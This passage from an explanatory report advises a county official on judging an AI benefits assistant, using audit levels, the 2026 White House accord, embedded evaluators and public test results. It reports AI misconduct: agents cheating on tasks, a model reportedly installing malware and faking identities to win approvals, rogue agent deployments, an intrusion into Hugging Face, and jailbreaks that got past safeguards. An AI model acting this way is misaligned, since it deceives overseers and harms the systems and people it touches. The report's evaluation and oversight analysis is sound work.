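The adviser can still judge claims about how the assistant performs in the county. She can find out whether it states the income limits correctly in Spanish, whether it refers a family with no food to a caseworker, and how much staff time it saves. She can draw questions from the county's records and check the answers with its caseworkers, so it matters little that she knows nothing about the model's training. When the model changes, she can ask the same kinds of questions again.

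The monthly check of 100 answers also gives some protection against a model that behaves better under test, because those answers went to residents. It works only for common faults. If the model gave one bad answer in 10,000, the county would have about an 11% chance of seeing one among the 1,200 answers it checks in a year.

She can also judge how much damage a misbehaving model could do. If the vendor has restricted the model's access to case files as the specification requires, the model cannot reveal a neighbour's file, however it misbehaves.

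She is much less qualified to advise if the vendor offers to let the assistant act as well as answer, for example by filling in applications and changing case records. The county would then need to know whether the model follows its instructions throughout a long task when nobody is watching. That depends on the model itself, and a month's pilot would reveal lapses only if they were frequent. The county would have the formal authority to decide, but nobody on its side would know enough to have real authority.

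The adviser can roughly sort the vendor's claims by asking whether a caseworker would recognise the failure and whether it would happen often enough to be seen. If both are true, she can usually judge the claim with a good sample. Otherwise she needs evidence from somebody with access inside the developer, or a design that makes the failure harmless.

### What an auditor could establish

The table sets out the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits of developers. Their estimates date from January 2026, and they were very uncertain about the costs.

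| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of one system, with a few internal documents about it | Most of what the company says | Already |
| 2: moderate assurance | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the inner workings of the main systems, samples of logs, incident records, staff from several departments | That the areas sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
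| 3: high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the computing hardware itself, and sites visited at short notice | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

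Level 1 was the best of current practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote. An auditor at this level might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could have missed a capability that takes skill to bring out, and would know little about the developer's other systems. Brundage and colleagues still think such an audit is better than the developer's word alone, and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.

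A buyer would gain more from level 2. Auditors would repeat a sample of the developer's tests, so they could catch a company that had published only its best results. They would also check that the model they examined is the one customers receive, which the county's adviser cannot do. They might still miss a fault in any system or department they had not sampled.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, partly because the tools for them are immature. One such tool, compute accounting, tracks how a company has used its computing power and could reveal a large undisclosed training run. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. Level 4 is meant for parties who expect each other to cheat, such as two governments checking compliance with an AI treaty, and a welfare office does not need that much certainty about an assistant.

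An accurate audit of one system can also mislead buyers of another. A developer runs many systems, including cheaper versions, versions for particular customers and unreleased models that only its staff use. An auditor might correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled, while the county's vendor rents a cheaper version that nobody examined. The adviser should ask which version an audit covered, at what level, and when. She will probably see only a summary, because Brundage and colleagues expect the full report to go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators.

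Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing. The cost and readiness figures deserve some caution for that reason.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control the companies accepted: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

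The AI Responsibility Accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light regulatory approach that Trump characterised as corporate self-policing. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner and negotiate what that examiner sees.

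The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA names no auditors, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced outside examiners.

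OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November and linked them to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings.

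The consultancy Accenture is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside the company being assessed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead it. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would fund themselves. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so it would do badly on the county's test of what an adviser sells. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

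METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so it has less financial reason to please developers. But it still relies on them for model access and free usage. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided both, which METR also uses for research and engineering.

Apollo has the most detailed terms of publication. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and write two public reports, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the AI blogger thezvi. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how such cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.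 If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

These terms are narrower than OpenAI had led people to expect. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent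 at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams. (Its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

Apollo's work has some features of a level 2 audit, since it lasts for months, covers unreleased models and training data, and includes interviews. It falls short of that level in one important respect, because OpenAI chooses the interviewees. The team will still see far more than a county's adviser could.

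Even a favourable report would cover only part of what the county needs to know. If Apollo found no sign that OpenAI's models work against their developers, the county could worry less about a model secretly pursuing its own aims, but the assistant might still tell residents the wrong deadline for food assistance. The report also would not cover the vendor's filter or the integrator's connection to the case records. After 31 December, though, the adviser can ask the vendor who audits its developer, who pays that auditor and which of its findings are public.

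### What government testers add

Governments also test frontier models. In the United States, this is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A gap that wide is hard to explain by bias, although CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American companies. In June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, the president ordered a voluntary system under which the government can examine frontier models before their release.

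FedScoop has reported that NIST and the General Services Administration are also working together to evaluate AI before federal agencies deploy it. This could help buyers more than a general test of a model, because the testers can start from the agency's planned use. A county could use the results if the two agencies published them with the version and settings they tested, though it would still have to check whether the federal office's tasks resemble its own.

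The UK's AI Security Institute has a narrower job. According to a UK government factsheet, it tests leading systems before and after release to find security risks and weaknesses in their safeguards, and works with developers to fix them. Unlike a regulator, it does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. It can find problems that no buyer's adviser would. In one test, Anthropic's Mythos reportedly tried to install malicious software and created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions, although nobody had specifically told it to. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

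Such findings are hard for buyers to use. The institute removes many of a public model's restrictions before testing, which is a sensible way to find out what the model could do if misused. But the county is buying the model with its restrictions on, together with the vendor's instructions and filter. The county's assistant might not do the frightening things found in testing, and the vendor might have connected the model unsafely even if the test results were reassuring.

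The institute may also publish results without naming the models they came from. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the institute had published detailed evaluations of only two models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and combined results for 22 unnamed models. Testers had broken through the safeguards of all 22 and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts, or about one for every 29 attempts.

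From these results, the adviser can tell the director that he should not rely on a model's built-in refusals to protect case files, since skilled attackers got past those of every model tested. This supports the requirement that the software itself restrict which files the assistant can open. She still won't know whether the bidder's model was among the 22, whether it did better than the others, or how many of those attacks the bidder's filter would have stopped. No one tested whether the models know the county's housing scheme, either.

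Raconteur adds that institutes in different countries use different methods, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences. The companies would benefit from preparing for only one set of tests, but the differences also make results harder for buyers to interpret. If one institute calls a model's safeguards strong and another calls them weak, the adviser may not be able to tell whether the model changed or the tests differed.

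### Reading a public comparison

Some private testers do name the models they compare. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One measure is how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

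A vendor that uses GPT-6.2 Astra might tell the county that its assistant is five times as honest as a rival's built on Fable 5.2. The adviser should first look at the number of scenarios, which was 25. If Gray Swan ran each one equally often, a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole difference between Astra and Fable, or between Fable and Neon, and the three might have ranked differently on another set of 25. But it would take at least 11 scenarios to produce the difference between Neon and Grok. The adviser can reasonably tell the director that the bottom two models cheated far more in these tests, and that the order of the top three should not influence his choice.

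She should then ask how the tests relate to the county's assistant. An agent that cheats on a task may, for example, report that it has finished when it has not. An assistant that only quotes benefit rules has fewer chances to do this than one that processes applications. The vendor's instructions could also make cheating more or less likely. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to ensure that such results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford adds that results become more variable as testers move from a model to a whole system, and to several agents working together.

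The two Google models differ by almost 55 percentage points, so the developer's name is a poor guide. A vendor that won the contract with Neon and later switched to Flash to save money could still truthfully say that it used a Google model. The tracker's results are another reason for the county to insist that the contract name the exact version.

The adviser can turn the general result into a small test of her own. She could copy the rule store, remove the manual pages that answer 40 benefit questions, and ask the assistant those questions, telling it to answer only from the manual and cite the page. It should reply that it cannot find the answer. If it invented a page half the time, she would almost certainly notice. If it did so 4.1% of the time, it would have about a 19% chance of inventing none in 40 replies, so she could not use this test to choose between the top models.

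### What closeness to developers costs

The examiners who know most about frontier models depend on the companies they examine. METR has been unusually open about this. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. An outsider with only a customer account could hardly have learned this.

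The terms of access affected what METR published. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information. METR writes that its need for good working relationships affected how readily it objected to cuts. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But the lack of comparisons makes the report less useful to buyers, who have to choose between developers.

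METR's later study of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic had a similar problem. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers therefore have to trust part of METR's reasoning without being able to check it, much as they would have had to trust Anthropic's.

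Evaluators with close ties to a vendor sometimes publish findings the vendor would not welcome. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR published this criticism despite its dependence on Anthropic, though outsiders cannot tell what else it might have written without that dependence.

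Access to an AI company does not guarantee knowledge either. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

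A national AI laboratory might get inside knowledge of frontier models without depending on the developers' goodwill. The United States could set one up as a federally funded research and development center, like those that MITRE runs. Its permanent staff would work on frontier models every day, so their skills would stay more current than those of an adviser who sees a new model twice a year.

The cost looks modest by federal standards. Based on estimates by Brundage and colleagues, level 2 audits of all six companies that signed the accord would cost about $6 million or more in total. If level 3 audits became feasible at, say, $5 million a year per company, the total would be $30 million a year, less than a tenth of what federal agencies committed to MITRE's centres in 2019.

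Access to a developer's training records is a bigger obstacle than money. The rules for such centres do not oblige a developer to open its records, so without a law or purchasing condition requiring it, the laboratory would have to negotiate access as METR does. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing requirements. This could provide some leverage over developers that want federal work, though a developer could still give up that work to keep its records closed.

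Like any such centre, the laboratory would also depend on its sponsor, and an administration that favours self-policing might not welcome a finding that a leading American model was unsafe. Recruiting would also be difficult, because many of the best candidates would come from developers and might hope to return. It would keep some findings secret, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers.

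On balance, a laboratory with a legal right of access would be worth having, because it could answer questions that the county's adviser cannot, and answer them once for thousands of buyers. It would help those buyers only if it also had to publish results for named versions, in terms an official could use. If it had neither a right of access nor a duty to publish, it would mostly repeat work that METR and CAISI already do. In either case, somebody would still have to test the assistant on questions from the county's residents.

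### How to state ignorance in a report

The easiest thing for the adviser to write about the new model is "No significant concerns were identified," but the director would probably read that as approval. It could mean that the adviser tested the model and found no fault, that she did not test it, or that nobody outside the developer can test it. These call for different decisions, so she should say which she means.

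| Vague wording | What she could write instead |
|---|---|
| "The model appears safe." | "In 300 questions about benefits, it made four serious errors. I have not tested whether it resists skilled attackers." |
| "The developer follows best practice." | "The developer says it tests every release. I have not seen the tests, and no outside auditor has published a review of this version." |
| "The risk is low." | "I cannot estimate how often it would change a record without permission. If the county keeps it from editing records, this does not matter." |
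| "Independent experts have assessed the model." | "An outside firm tested an earlier version for three weeks. The developer paid, and the tests did not cover benefit advice." |

Where she can estimate a probability, she should give a range and show the director whether its width affects his decision. Suppose she thinks the chance that the model causes a serious incident in its first year is between 1% and 20%. If the assistant can only answer questions, the county gains $80,000 a year and an incident would cost it $100,000. The expected loss is then between $1,000 and $20,000, so the purchase makes sense anywhere in the range. If the assistant can also edit case records, the county saves another $30,000, but an incident would cost an additional $500,000. This adds between $5,000 and $100,000 to the expected loss, and the change pays only if the chance of an incident is below 6%. Her range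 includes chances above and below 6%, so she should advise the county to keep the assistant from editing records for now. A cautious director might want a wider margin even when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss.

The adviser should state each gap in her knowledge beside the recommendation it affects, and give the recommendation an expiry date. She might write, "I tested record editing on 60 invented cases and saw no unauthorised change, which shows only that the rate is probably below 5%. The developer has run longer tests but has not shared the results. I advise against letting the assistant edit records until we have seen those results or completed 1,000 supervised edits. This advice expires on 1 March, or sooner if the vendor changes the model."

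The adviser's report should also list any evidence she requested but did not receive, and why. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The adviser should be more careful about doing so, because a small vendor may have no right to the developer's records. A vendor that asked the developer and passed on its refusal is much less worrying than one that did not reply to three requests.

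Some advisers will worry that a page of unanswered questions makes them look unqualified. The director can reduce that worry by asking for the page in the adviser's contract, along with who could answer each question and what that would cost. If a security specialist could settle one question in two days, the director can decide whether to pay for that work before signing with the vendor.
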